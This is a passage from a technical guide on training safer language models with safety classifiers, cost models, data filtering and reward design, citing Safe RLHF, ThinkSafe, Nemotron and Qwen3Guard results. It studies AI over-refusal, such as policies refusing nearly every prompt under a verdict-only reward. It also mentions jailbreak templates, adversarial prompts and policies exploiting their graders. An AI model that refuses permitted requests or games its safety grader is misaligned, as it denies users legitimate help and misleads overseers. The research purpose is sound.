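
Dai and colleagues also tried using a safety classifier's logits in place of the cost model. GPT-4 compared the trained policy's answers with those of the original Alpaca-7B, and harmlessness improved much less than with the cost model. One plausible reason is that a classifier trained only on labels learns little about how to distinguish bad answers from worse ones. If all the answers to a prompt are harmful, the policy then gets little guidance toward less harmful ones.

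This result may not carry over to current classifiers. The experiment tested one classifier on one 7-billion-parameter policy, before Llama Guard came out. The models in the previous section use more capable base models, and most were trained on far more data than the first Llama Guard.

More recent results are encouraging for classifiers. Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with WildGuard's probabilities as the reward and no cost model. The attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to 4.0% in one run and 6.3% in another. But the average harm score on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, rose from 0.018 to 0.046 and 0.031, respectively.

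The same study gives some evidence that finer gradations help. With Jev as the grader, using its probabilities as the reward gave attack success rates of 4.0% and 15.3% in two runs, while reducing each probability to a yes-or-no verdict gave 16.3% and 16.7%. The evidence is thin because the second run with probabilities was hardly better than the yes-or-no runs.

Neither Han nor Lee and colleagues trained a Safe RLHF cost model for comparison, so the 2023 ablation is still the most direct test. But it is a poor guide to how a 2026 classifier would perform. A developer whose classifier fits the intended harm policy should probably try its probabilities first. Collecting comparisons makes more sense if the model being trained often writes several answers that differ a lot in severity but are all on the same side of the boundary between safe and unsafe.

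### The released models and data

The Safe RLHF project released its reward models, cost models and training data under the name Beaver, which also covers the policies from the three rounds. On the project's test prompts, people judged 2.45% of the final policy's answers harmful, compared with 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's.

The newer PKU-SafeRLHF dataset is a better starting point for training a new cost model. It has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 labelled answers and 166,800 preference pairs, covering 19 categories of harm. It also grades the harm in each unsafe answer as minor (can be put right without outside help), moderate (needs government or professional intervention) or severe (needs a national or international response).

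A classifier can learn these levels, but not equally well. Ji and colleagues' classifier had an F1 of 0.81 for moderate harm, 0.67 for severe harm and 0.49 for minor harm. A developer could use its output to set larger penalties for more harmful answers without training a cost model, but the classifier would miss many minor harms.

The dataset has some limitations:

- Three Alpaca models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote all the answers, and language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts.
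- Annotators saw GPT-4's suggested labels and analysis before deciding. They agreed with GPT-4 82.3% of the time, but its suggestions probably influenced them.
- The licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, does not allow commercial use.

Researchers still use the Beaver models in 2026, often to evaluate answers. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) scores test answers with the unified reward and cost models, flipping the sign of the cost so that higher means safer, and uses GPT-5.1 as a separate judge. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) uses the Beaver models instead of proprietary judges, partly because the Beaver weights cannot change without notice. It reports that they agree well with human annotations of 100 answers and rival GPT-4o and other much larger models. With only 100 answers, a difference of a few percentage points between judges could easily be due to chance.

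*SEDATE* (2026), a study of aggression in multilingual models, uses the Beaver cost model to compare safety across languages. It divides each answer's cost by the answer's length, which can distort the results because the model scores each answer as a whole. For example, a 400-token answer with a cost of 8 would get 0.02 per token, while a 50-token answer with a cost of 2 would get 0.04, so the milder answer would look twice as harmful.

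Researchers also still use the data in training experiments. Lee and colleagues took some of their harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, used a 10,000-item version to test a new training algorithm on Pythia-70m, a model about a hundredth the size of Alpaca-7B. An experiment this small can show that an algorithm converges, but it provides little evidence about the safety of a large assistant. Zhang and colleagues' preference pairs, described earlier, are a more direct use of the released models in post-training.

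### Extending the method to images

In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to models that take both images and text. They first needed prompts in which the image contributed to the harm, so they built a new dataset, BeaverTails-V. Adding the image raised the attack success rate against Qwen2-VL-7B from 3.6% to 27.6% on BeaverTails-V, compared with a rise from 4.0% to 10.8% on SPA-VL, an existing dataset.

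Simple safe and unsafe labels worked less well with images, because annotators focused on different parts of a picture and reached different conclusions. The researchers therefore added the three severity levels from PKU-SafeRLHF. They also scored safety from −3 to 3, where negative scores mean harm. A basic refusal gets 0 or 1, while a refusal with useful warnings or advice gets 2 or 3.

The severity levels seem to have helped. A guard model trained with binary labels had an accuracy of 78% and wrongly flagged 47% of safe examples. The version trained with severity levels reached 85% and wrongly flagged 20%. At that rate, using this guard as a harmlessness term would still penalise many good answers.

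Ji and colleagues found the constrained training very unstable, and often could not tell whether the data, the settings or the method was the cause. They added a limit, which they call a budget bound, to stabilize it. They report that the final method improved safety by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%.

### Scoring answers from a stronger policy

A cost model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data. The Beaver cost models were trained on answers from Alpaca-7B and the policies trained from it, and these answers tend to be much simpler than a current model's. A stronger policy might give harmful help in technical language, or spread it across a long answer that looks responsible, and the cost model's training data may contain few examples of either.

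Answer length is a more concrete problem when reusing a cost model. Dai and colleagues trained the cost models for all three rounds with a limit of 512 tokens. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* allows answers of up to 2,048 tokens and scores them with the unified models from the same project. If the scoring code cuts off a long answer, the cost model can miss harmful details near the end. If the code keeps the whole answer, the model has to score text that is probably longer than any it was trained on.

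The mismatch can also grow during a single training run. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies this for ordinary reward models, which usually learn from the starting model's answers and become less accurate as the policy changes. Its remedy is to retrain the reward model on the same data, giving more weight to answers the current policy is more likely to write. This improved accuracy on the current policy's answers without new labels.

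Reweighting probably can't make the Beaver data suitable for a much stronger policy. It can only emphasise answers already in the dataset, and Alpaca-7B may never have written anything like the new policy's answers. Dai and colleagues avoided much of this problem by collecting new judgements in every round. Safe RLHF-V had a similar gap because its answer-writing models rarely produced concise refusals, so the researchers took refusals from another model and made them 4% of the answers.

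Some evidence suggests that a cost model can generalise. Ji and colleagues' 2024 cost and reward models largely matched human judgements of answers from several models not represented in their training data. But the models that wrote those answers also date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about policies trained in 2026.

Before reusing a cost model, a developer can label a sample of the new policy's answers and check whether the model ranks them correctly by harm and whether zero separates the safe answers from the harmful ones. If the ranking is good but zero is in the wrong place, a correction like Han's may be enough. If the ranking is poor, the developer needs new comparisons or a different grader. The sample should include answers from every stage of a trial training run, because Han found that the grader's error on harm changed as the policy changed.

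## Filtering training data and sampled answers with a classifier

A developer can use a safety classifier to choose what the policy trains on, without using the classifier's outputs in a reward. The policy then isn't rewarded for finding harmful answers that the classifier misses, but it is trained to imitate any that pass the filter.

When a language model writes the answers, developers often add rejection sampling. They generate several answers to each prompt and keep only those that pass the filter.

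### The procedure

A full pipeline has five steps:

1. Screen the prompts. Remove duplicates and label each remaining prompt as harmful or harmless.
2. Generate several answers to each prompt.
3. Run the classifier on each answer together with its prompt, and record a harm label and a refusal label.
4. Keep or drop each answer according to the type of prompt.
5. Read a sample of the dropped answers, sorted by topic, and list the prompts that have no answers left.

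The rules for step 4 follow from the four outcomes described earlier:

| Prompt | Keep | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusals | Harmful answers |
| Harmless | Harmless answers that comply | Refusals and harmful answers |

The developer also has to decide in advance whether to keep answers that respond to a harmful prompt by offering something safer, because a filter that requires a refusal may drop them.

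Mistakes in step 1 are especially damaging. If a harmless prompt is labeled "harmful", the filter keeps refusals to it and may drop helpful answers, so the policy learns to over-refuse.

### Why most discarded examples can be harmless

Suppose that 2% of a dataset of 100,000 examples are harmful, and that a classifier with 75% recall and a 3% false-positive rate filters it. The classifier removes 1,500 of the 2,000 harmful examples and 2,940 of the 98,000 harmless ones. About two thirds of the removed examples are harmless, and about 0.5% of the remaining examples are harmful.

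In general, if π is the harmful share of the data, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, the harmless share of the discarded examples is

(1 − π)f / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The result depends heavily on π. Here is the same classifier on three datasets of 100,000 examples:

| Harmful before filtering | Harmful examples removed | Harmless examples removed | Harmless share of discards | Harmful after filtering |
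|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,500 | 2,940 | 66% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 15,000 | 2,400 | 14% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 37,500 | 1,500 | 4% | 20.5% |

If most of the data is clean, it makes sense to recheck the flagged examples, perhaps with a larger classifier, because many of them are harmless. If half the data is harmful, nearly all the flagged examples are harmful, but so are a fifth of the examples that passed, so it makes more sense to recheck the ones that passed.

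A filter that loses 3% of the harmless data overall will lose more on some topics than on others. For *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 12,175 prompts that sound dangerous but should be harmless. WildGuard judged 157 of them harmful, or 1.3%. It flagged none of the 95 prompts about historical events, 3.5% of those using political metaphors, and about 6% each of those asking for statistics and those using journalistic or satirical exaggeration. The last two groups had fewer than 100 prompts each, and some of the flagged prompts may have been harmful. Even so, a filter with a low overall error rate could remove a noticeable part of one kind of harmless request.

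### How a harm-only filter favours refusals

A filter that checks only for harm keeps nearly all refusals but removes some other answers, so refusals make up a larger share of what is left.

This example uses invented numbers. It has 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless prompts that touch on sensitive subjects, with one answer to each. The filter catches 75% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of helpful ones. The rate of wrong flags is higher than before because the subjects are sensitive. The last column adds a perfect refusal label and applies the rules in the earlier table.

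| | No filter | Harm label only | Harm and refusal labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts: refusals | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Harmful prompts: harmful answers | 600 | 150 | 0 |
| Harmless prompts: refusals | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Harmless prompts: helpful answers | 800 | 720 | 720 |
| Refusals among all answers | 30% | 41% | 36% |
| Refusals among answers to harmless prompts | 20% | 22% | 0% |

The harm-only filter raises the overall share of refusals from 30% to 41%. Much of that increase is good because it comes from removing harmful answers. The problem is that the filter keeps all 200 refusals of harmless requests, which now make up a slightly larger share of the answers to harmless prompts.

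The refusal label removes those 200 answers. It also removes the 150 harmful answers that the harm label missed, since none of them is a refusal. It can't bring back the 80 helpful answers that the filter wrongly flagged, so the developer still has to inspect the discards or generate more answers to those prompts. Real refusal labels are also sometimes wrong and will remove some good answers.

### How NVIDIA built its safety data

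NVIDIA used a content-safety classifier to filter training answers for one of its open-weight models, as *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes. NVIDIA collected harmful prompts and jailbreak attempts from four existing datasets and balanced them with safe prompts. It wrapped the harmful prompts in instructions that lead a model to refuse in a suitable way. For prompts about self-harm, for example, the instructions encourage the model to mention suicide prevention helplines. The classifier then filtered the answers before supervised fine-tuning.

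NVIDIA also used a classifier to build preference pairs:

| Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A safe answer, made in much the same way as the fine-tuning data | A harmful answer, obtained with a jailbreak template or found by the classifier among ordinary answers |
| Harmless | An ordinary answer that the classifier passes as safe | A deliberate over-refusal, obtained with a refusal template |

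Five open models generated the answers, and NVIDIA randomly picked one suitable pair per prompt. It trained a reward model on these pairs, then used that model to score the policy's answers in reinforcement learning. The classifier's mistakes could therefore affect the policy through the reward model.

Base rates matter again when developers use a classifier to find harmful answers to serve as rejected examples. If a well-behaved model gives a harmful answer only 2% of the time, two thirds of the answers flagged by the classifier in the earlier example would be harmless. The reward model would then learn to penalize some good answers. Jailbreak templates reduce this problem by making harmful answers more common. If they make 40% of the answers harmful, only about 6% of the answers flagged by the same classifier would be harmless.

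Without the deliberate over-refusals, refusals would win most of the safety pairs, and a reward model trained on those pairs could learn to prefer refusals everywhere. NVIDIA describes a safety check on the chosen answers to harmless prompts but no refusal check. If one of the five models refused a harmless prompt without being instructed to, that refusal could end up as the chosen answer.

For the second model, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adds prompts designed to provoke over-refusals, demographic bias and the reproduction of copyrighted text. It also replaces the simple choice between refusing and complying with a set of response modes. The pipeline picks a mode for each prompt from its metadata, its safety category and the output of several small classifiers, which detect such things as self-harm risk or hidden malicious instructions. Depending on the mode, the answer should:

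- offer supportive resources, such as a helpline
- refuse with a brief explanation
- answer the harmless part of the request and ignore the malicious part.

NVIDIA generates each example in two stages, first writing a short reasoning trace that identifies what is unsafe about the prompt and what limits the answer should respect, then generating the answer from that trace. A moderation classifier then removes any answer it flags as unsafe. This filter can catch harmful answers but probably not the wrong kind of response. If someone mentions self-harm and the model gives a bare refusal instead of a helpline number, the classifier would still pass the answer as safe.

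Neither model's main results include a safety benchmark, so the two reports are useful for showing how to filter but give little idea of how much the filtering helped. NVIDIA also doesn't name the classifier it used for Nemotron 3 Nano.

### Getting safe answers to harmful prompts

Filtering works only if the model produces some acceptable answers. Sampling more answers per prompt raises the chance of finding one, but also the chance that the classifier passes a harmful one. Suppose a model always gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt, and the classifier misses 25% of harmful answers. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of five answers gets through is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. In practice the misses would probably be correlated, because the answers would resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower.

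A stricter rule keeps a prompt only if all five of its answers pass, then picks one answer at random. The chance of keeping the always-harmful prompt falls to 0.1%. But if the model's answers to another prompt pass 80% of the time, the rule keeps that prompt only a third of the time, so the data ends up full of prompts that the model already handled well.

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested the stricter rule on Qwen3-8B, which can reason before it answers. They measured safety as the average of four rates, where lower is better: harmful answers on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and over-refusal on XSTest. The average rose from 19.6% before fine-tuning to 21.3% after it, so the filtered data did not help.

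ThinkSafe makes safe answers easier to obtain by adding an instruction before each harmful prompt, which tells the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The model then writes a reasoning trace and an answer. Llama Guard 3 removes any response it labels unsafe, and the model trains on the rest without the added instruction. Harmless prompts get no instruction, but their answers go through the same filter. With only one answer per prompt, ThinkSafe lowered Qwen3-8B's safety average to 4.5%.

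The two runs differ in both the added instruction and the rule for keeping prompts, so they don't show how well the model would have done if the researchers had left out the instruction and kept any safe answer among the five.

### Why developers filter the model's own answers

A larger model could write the safe answers instead, but Lee and colleagues argue that training on the policy's own answers disturbs its other abilities less. Their argument uses the same KL divergence as the penalty in reinforcement learning. Let a be the share of the original model's answers that pass the filter, and let π_ref⁺ be the distribution of those answers. For any other source q whose answers all pass the filter,

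KL(q ‖ π_ref) = −log a + KL(q ‖ π_ref⁺)

The first term is the same for every source. The second is zero only if q matches the model's own accepted answers, so those answers are the filtered data closest to the original model. ThinkSafe's data match them on harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, the added instruction changes which safe answers the model tends to write, so the match is no longer exact.

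The same analysis bounds how much filtering can change the quality of the training answers. For Qwen3-8B, the filter removed 0.74% of the answers to harmless prompts, so their average accuracy can change by at most 0.74 percentage points. This bound applies only to the data, and the trained model may also change for other reasons.

The experiments mostly support the argument. Training Qwen3-1.7B on answers from a similarly sized DeepSeek model lowered its average score on four reasoning benchmarks by 22.6 percentage points. Training on SafeChain, an earlier dataset of filtered answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, lowered most models' reasoning scores but raised Qwen3-8B's.

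SafeChain also shows that data can pass a safety filter and still make a model less safe. After training on SafeChain, Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 41.2% of StrongREJECT prompts, up from 8.3%. The new examples may have weakened refusals the model had already learned. A filter can't detect this because it checks each example separately.

Keeping the reasoning trace also seems to matter. When the researchers removed the traces only from the refusals, the safety average of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 29.5% to 44.4%, and Qwen3-4B's reasoning score fell from 77.2% to 57.8%. The smallest Qwen3 model became slightly safer without the traces but lost some reasoning ability.

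### Replacing Llama Guard 3 with WildGuard

Lee and colleagues repeated ThinkSafe with WildGuard instead of Llama Guard 3 as the filter. R1-Distill models are smaller models that learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Model | Safety, before | Safety, Llama Guard 3 | Safety, WildGuard | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, Llama Guard 3 | Reasoning, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
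| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.2 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 35.3 | 17.4 | 17.0 | 64.9 | 64.4 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.6 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 74.5 | 77.2 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.6 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 76.1 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 50.2 | 42.2 | 43.2 | 53.8 | 57.3 | 57.0 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 43.7 | 29.5 | 28.5 | 69.2 | 69.6 | 70.6 |

*Averages in percent. Lower is better for safety, and higher is better for reasoning.*

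The results from the two filters differed by about one point at most. Llama Guard 3 also judged the harmful answers in the evaluation, so if training on answers it had approved only taught a model to satisfy Llama Guard 3, the WildGuard versions should have scored clearly worse.

The similarity is weaker evidence on whether the choice of classifier matters in general. Llama Guard 3 removed 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's answers to harmful prompts and 4.8% of Qwen3-0.6B's. The added instruction had already made nearly all the answers safe, so no reasonable filter could have changed the data much. The exception was R1-Distill 1.5B, which lost 12.9% of its answers to harmful prompts and 11.0% of its answers to harmless ones.

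Llama Guard 3 doesn't label refusals, so it could not remove refusals of harmless prompts from the training data. Over-refusal on XSTest rose for six of the seven models that Lee and colleagues trained with it, though never by more than two percentage points. The refusals in the training data could explain such a small rise even if the filtering did not contribute to it.

The safety average can also hide severe over-refusal. A different method, DirectRefusal, trains the model to refuse without reasoning. It left Qwen3-0.6B refusing 83.6% of the safe XSTest prompts, yet the model's safety average improved from 48.2% to 43.9% (lower is better).

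### Filtering by refusal label

López-Ávila and colleagues wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and targeted persuasion but keep answering factual questions about politics. A standard harm label can't handle this case. Llama Guard 3's elections category covers false information about how voting works, so persuasive propaganda can pass as safe. The researchers instead decided which prompts the model should refuse and used WildGuard's refusal label to check whether it did.

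They obtained refusals much as ThinkSafe does, with an added instruction and one attempt per prompt. WildGuard rejected the answers to 8,009 prompts (19.9%). ThinkSafe's harm filter removed only 0.16% of the same model's answers to ThinkSafe's own harmful prompts. The prompts differ, so the difference in labels may not explain the whole gap. But a persuasive political speech can comply fully with the request without breaking a general harm policy, and only the refusal label would catch it.

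Dropping those prompts could remove the hardest cases from the training data. The researchers tried two alternatives. One generates new answers to the same prompt, with a stronger instruction if the first attempts fail, and it left only 79 prompts without a refusal. The other copies a general refusal from a different prompt, which takes less compute but gives a less specific answer. The results don't show that either alternative produces a better final model than dropping the prompts. Generating several answers also helps identify prompts that draw both good and bad answers, which are useful in reinforcement learning.

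Training on the checked refusals sharply reduced harmful answers but also caused severe over-refusal. After four passes through the data from the first repair, the model refused 84.8% of manipulative political prompts, up from 9.5%. Its average rate of harmful answers on three general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74% of the safe XSTest prompts, up from 2%. Every example in this run was a correct refusal of a prompt the researchers wanted the model to refuse, so filtering individual examples would not have prevented the problem.

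Adding about 5,000 harmless prompts with helpful answers corrected most of it:

| Refusal data | Helpful answers added | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per prompt | From SafeChain, unchecked | 15.2% |
| One attempt per prompt | From Qwen3-8B, checked with WildGuard | 5.2% |
| One attempt, then copied refusals | From SafeChain, unchecked | 25.2% |
| One attempt, then copied refusals | From Qwen3-8B, checked with WildGuard | 4.4% |

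The model's own checked answers worked better in both cases, but harmful answers rose modestly. Rerunning similar recipes with a different random seed changed XSTest over-refusal by up to 8 percentage points, so the 10-point improvement in the first pair is less certain than the 21-point improvement in the second.

The researchers also wrote pairs of political prompts on the same subject, one harmless and one harmful. One prompt might ask what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, while the other asks for an argument that its enforcement of the policy was malicious. Adding the harmless prompts to the training data cut over-refusal on similar held-out prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%, but refusal of the harmful prompts also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. This looks like a good tradeoff for a narrow harm policy, and it addresses the boundary between harmless and harmful requests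 more directly than adding general chat data does.

WildGuard filtered the refusals for training and also measured refusals in the final tests, so any consistent error in how it classifies them would affect both the training data and the results. Llama Guard 3 classified the harmful answers separately, so that part of the result doesn't depend on WildGuard.

### How much the filter itself contributes

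These pipelines change several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much the classifier contributed. For ThinkSafe's larger models, the filter removed so little that training on unfiltered data would probably have given nearly the same result. A run without the filter would be more informative for R1-Distill 1.5B, where the filter rejected more than a tenth of the data.

López-Ávila and colleagues come closer to isolating the filter's effect. They built two sets of about 5,000 harmless political prompts, 4,961 of them shared, and had Qwen3-8B answer both. They left one set unchecked and used WildGuard to remove refusals from the other. Replacing SafeChain's answers had increased harmful answers, but switching from the unchecked set to the checked one did not bring the same increase. This suggests that the increase came more from the source of the answers than from the check, although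 the sets were not perfectly matched.

WildGuard rejected only 63 of the model's answers to 12,018 dangerous-sounding but harmless prompts, so the refusal check probably had little to remove. Filtering out refusals to harmless prompts should matter more for a model that already over-refuses.

Filtering can also be competitive with using the classifier's score as a reward. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The reward combined a guard model's safety score with a check on the answer's format.

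| Method | Safety average | Reasoning average | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL penalty on harmless prompts | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.5 |

ThinkSafe produced a safer model than GRPO and took about a seventh of the time. Adding the KL penalty closed most of the gap in reasoning. The comparison covers one small model and one reward design, and GRPO sampled its answers without the instruction that helped ThinkSafe produce safe ones. It is still a good reason to try filtered fine-tuning first, particularly when the model can refuse harmful requests but often doesn't.

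## Turning a classifier's verdict into a reward

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two reinforcement learning runs that the Qwen team carried out in October 2025. Both used the same starting model, classifier and set of harmful prompts, but their rewards differed. One reward used only the classifier's verdict, while the other also took refusals and helpfulness into account. Comparing the runs shows fairly clearly what happens when a verdict is used as a reward.

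### The two rewards

The model, Qwen3-4B, can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. Call the prompt x, the reasoning t and the final answer y. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard checks both t and y. With the verdict alone, the reward is

r = 1 if t and y are both safe, and 0 otherwise

Here "safe" excludes anything that Qwen3Guard labels "controversial". A refusal gets the same reward as the most helpful safe answer.

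The hybrid reward adds H, a helpfulness reward model's score for the final answer:

- r = min(−10, H) if t or y is unsafe
- r = min(−5, H) if y is a refusal
- r = H otherwise.

The first line that fits applies, so a refusal that follows unsafe reasoning gets −10 or less. Qwen3Guard also provides the refusal label.

H comes from Qwen's *WorldPM-72B-HelpSteer2*, a reward model 18 times the size of the policy. Its model card gives no range for the scores, but the caps of −10 and −5 work as intended only if nearly all ordinary answers score above −5. A clumsy but harmless answer with a score of −7, for example, would rank below a refusal with a score of −5. A developer who uses another helpfulness model should therefore score a sample of answers and set new caps.

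### The training prompts

The team took its prompts from the two harmful parts of WildJailbreak's training set. According to *WildTeaming at Scale*, these contain 50,050 direct requests written by GPT-4 and 82,728 adversarial prompts, which language models made by rewriting direct requests with two to seven jailbreak tactics. Some of the direct requests are only mildly harmful. One asks the model to diagnose whether the user's symptoms indicate a psychotic disorder, which a model could answer safely and usefully.

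Qwen3-4B answered each prompt eight times with reasoning and eight times without. The team then removed prompts whose eight answers were all safe or all unsafe, because identical verdicts give the policy nothing to learn from. This left about 13,700 samples with reasoning and 6,700 without. If the team started from all 132,778 prompts, it generated and graded roughly two million answers and kept about 10% of the prompts with reasoning and 5% without.

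These shares are surprisingly low. WildGuard classified about 35% of the untrained model's direct answers to the test prompts as unsafe. If each answer to a training prompt independently had a 35% chance of being unsafe, about 97% of prompts would have produced a mixture of safe and unsafe answers. Qwen3-4B therefore seems to be either reliably safe or reliably unsafe on most prompts.

The filter removes the prompts that the model always answers unsafely, which are arguably the most important ones. But reinforcement learning can't reward a safe answer that the policy never produces. The large improvement on unseen prompts suggests that what the policy learned from prompts it sometimes answered safely carried over to harder ones.

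The training data contained no harmless prompts, so the hybrid's refusal penalty applied to harmful requests, unlike the penalty in the prompt-dependent rewards covered in the next section. The policy could earn a high reward only by answering harmful requests with something safe and useful.

### How a refusal scores within a group

The team trained with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which, like GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, define the advantage of answer i as

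A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation cover the rewards of all answers in the group. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. GSPO differs from GRPO mainly in correcting for slightly outdated samples once per answer instead of once per token. This suits a safety verdict, which also applies to a whole answer.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to one prompt. One is unsafe, one is a refusal, and the other two are safe answers with helpfulness scores of 3 and 1.

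| Answer | Reward, verdict alone | Advantage, verdict alone | Reward, hybrid | Advantage, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0 | −1.73 | −10 | −1.42 |
| Refusal | 1 | +0.58 | −5 | −0.44 |
| Safe, helpfulness 3 | 1 | +0.58 | 3 | +1.12 |
| Safe, helpfulness 1 | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.73 |

With the verdict alone, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the refusal's advantage is 0.25 / 0.43, or +0.58. Both useful answers get the same advantage. Under the hybrid, the mean reward is −2.75 and the standard deviation is about 5.12, so the refusal's advantage is −0.44. Training then makes the refusal less likely and both useful answers more likely.

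The hybrid still reinforces a refusal when the other three answers in the group are all unsafe. Each unsafe answer gets a reward of −10 and the refusal gets −5, so the refusal's advantage is +1.73 and each unsafe answer's is −0.58. The verdict alone gives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 but the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale.

The two rewards also differ when a group has no unsafe answers. If the group contains two refusals and the same two helpful answers, the verdict alone gives all four a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. The hybrid gives each refusal an advantage of −0.98 and the helpful answers +1.26 and +0.70.

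When the reward is the verdict alone, a refusal that Qwen3Guard labels safe receives the maximum reward of 1, so its advantage is never negative. Training can make refusals more common, and this reward has no direct way to reverse that.

### When refusing is the better bet

Another way to compare the rewards is by how risky an attempt at a helpful answer can be before refusing has a higher expected reward. Let q be the probability that Qwen3Guard labels the attempt unsafe, and suppose refusals always pass.

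If the reward is the verdict alone, an attempt earns 1 − q on average and a refusal earns 1, so refusing earns more whenever the risk q is above zero.

Under the hybrid, an attempt with helpfulness h earns (1 − q)h − 10q on average, compared with −5 for a refusal. Refusing is better only if

q > (h + 5) / (h + 10)

The threshold is about 55% for h = 1 and about 62% for h = 3. These figures are rough because the calculation uses average raw rewards and ignores the rescaling within each group, but they help explain why one policy learned to refuse almost everything and the other almost nothing.

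It also suggests that the hybrid tolerates a lot of risk. A developer who wants the policy to refuse sooner can raise the refusal cap. Raising it from −5 to −1 lowers the threshold for h = 1 from 55% to 18%.

### Results

The team tested both policies on WildJailbreak's evaluation set. They judged safety with WildGuard and the much larger Qwen3-235B rather than Qwen3Guard, which had been used in the training reward. WildGuard also labelled the refusals.

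| | Direct: before | Direct: verdict alone | Direct: hybrid | Reasoning: before | Reasoning: verdict alone | Reasoning: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, judged by WildGuard | 64.7 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 59.0 | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | 47.5 | 99.7 | 86.5 | 43.8 | 99.7 | 83.4 |
| Refusals | 12.9 | 96.6 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 95.2 | 6.2 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (chat) | 9.5 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 11.7 | 16.6 |
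| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 19.1 | 19.5 | 18.2 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.7 | 48.4 | 46.7 | 47.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 41.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 51.2 |

*All figures are percentages. Arena-Hard is a win rate judged by GPT-4.1.*

In this test, the verdict alone produced a policy that was almost perfectly safe but refused nearly everything. The hybrid lowered safety by about two points by WildGuard's count (the stricter judge found a larger gap, discussed below under grader exploitation). Refusals fell from 12.9% to 5.3% without reasoning but barely changed with it.

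The refusals don't seem to have spread to ordinary requests. After training on the verdict alone, the policy lost only one or two points on Arena-Hard. It also kept its mathematics and coding scores, which it could not have done if it had been refusing those questions. It seems to have learned to refuse prompts like those in WildJailbreak.

The hybrid raised the Arena-Hard score in both modes, presumably because of the helpfulness score, even though training used only harmful prompts. With reasoning, however, GPQA fell by 4.7 points and AIME by 2.1, which the technical report plays down. The report gives a single figure for each score and no repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the fall on GPQA is worth checking before reusing the method.

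Qwen has released the hybrid-trained policy as Qwen3-4B-SafeRL. The technical report compares its response with the original model's on a prompt that asks, supposedly for a thriller, how someone might make a grandmother's fall down the stairs look accidental. The original model describes a mechanical trap and a cover-up. The trained model offers advice on motive, misdirection and consequences, but leaves out the method. This is a single hand-picked example, but it shows how a model can answer safely without refusing.

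### Which prompts the refusal rate covers

The evaluation set contains 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, and the technical report doesn't make clear which of them the 96.6% refusal rate covers. The rate could therefore reflect mostly correct behaviour or include a lot of over-refusal.

If the model answered each of the 210 harmless prompts once, the 5.3% rate can't come from those prompts alone, because eleven refusals would be 5.2% and twelve would be 5.7%. The rate must then cover either the harmful prompts or the whole set.

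If the 96.6% refusal rate covers the whole set, the policy trained on the verdict alone refused about 2,135 prompts. At most 2,000 of those can be harmful, so it must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones, or 64%. With reasoning, the minimum is about half. If the rate covers only harmful prompts, it provides no evidence of over-refusal.

Severe over-refusal is plausible either way. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports a related supervised fine-tuning experiment on a Llama 2 7B model. After training on only the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, the model refused 54.4% of harmless adversarial prompts, compared with 1.6% after training on both the harmful and harmless prompts. With only the direct harmful prompts, the rate was 2.0%. The model seems to have learned to refuse prompts with jailbreak-style wording, and Qwen's training data had the same imbalance.

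The hybrid result is easier to interpret. Even if every refusal was of a harmful prompt, the policy without reasoning still responded to about 94% of the harmful prompts without refusing. Its safety therefore depends on the quality of those responses and on the graders' ability to judge them, which is much harder than checking a refusal. For requests where even partial help would be dangerous, a developer may prefer a policy that refuses more often.

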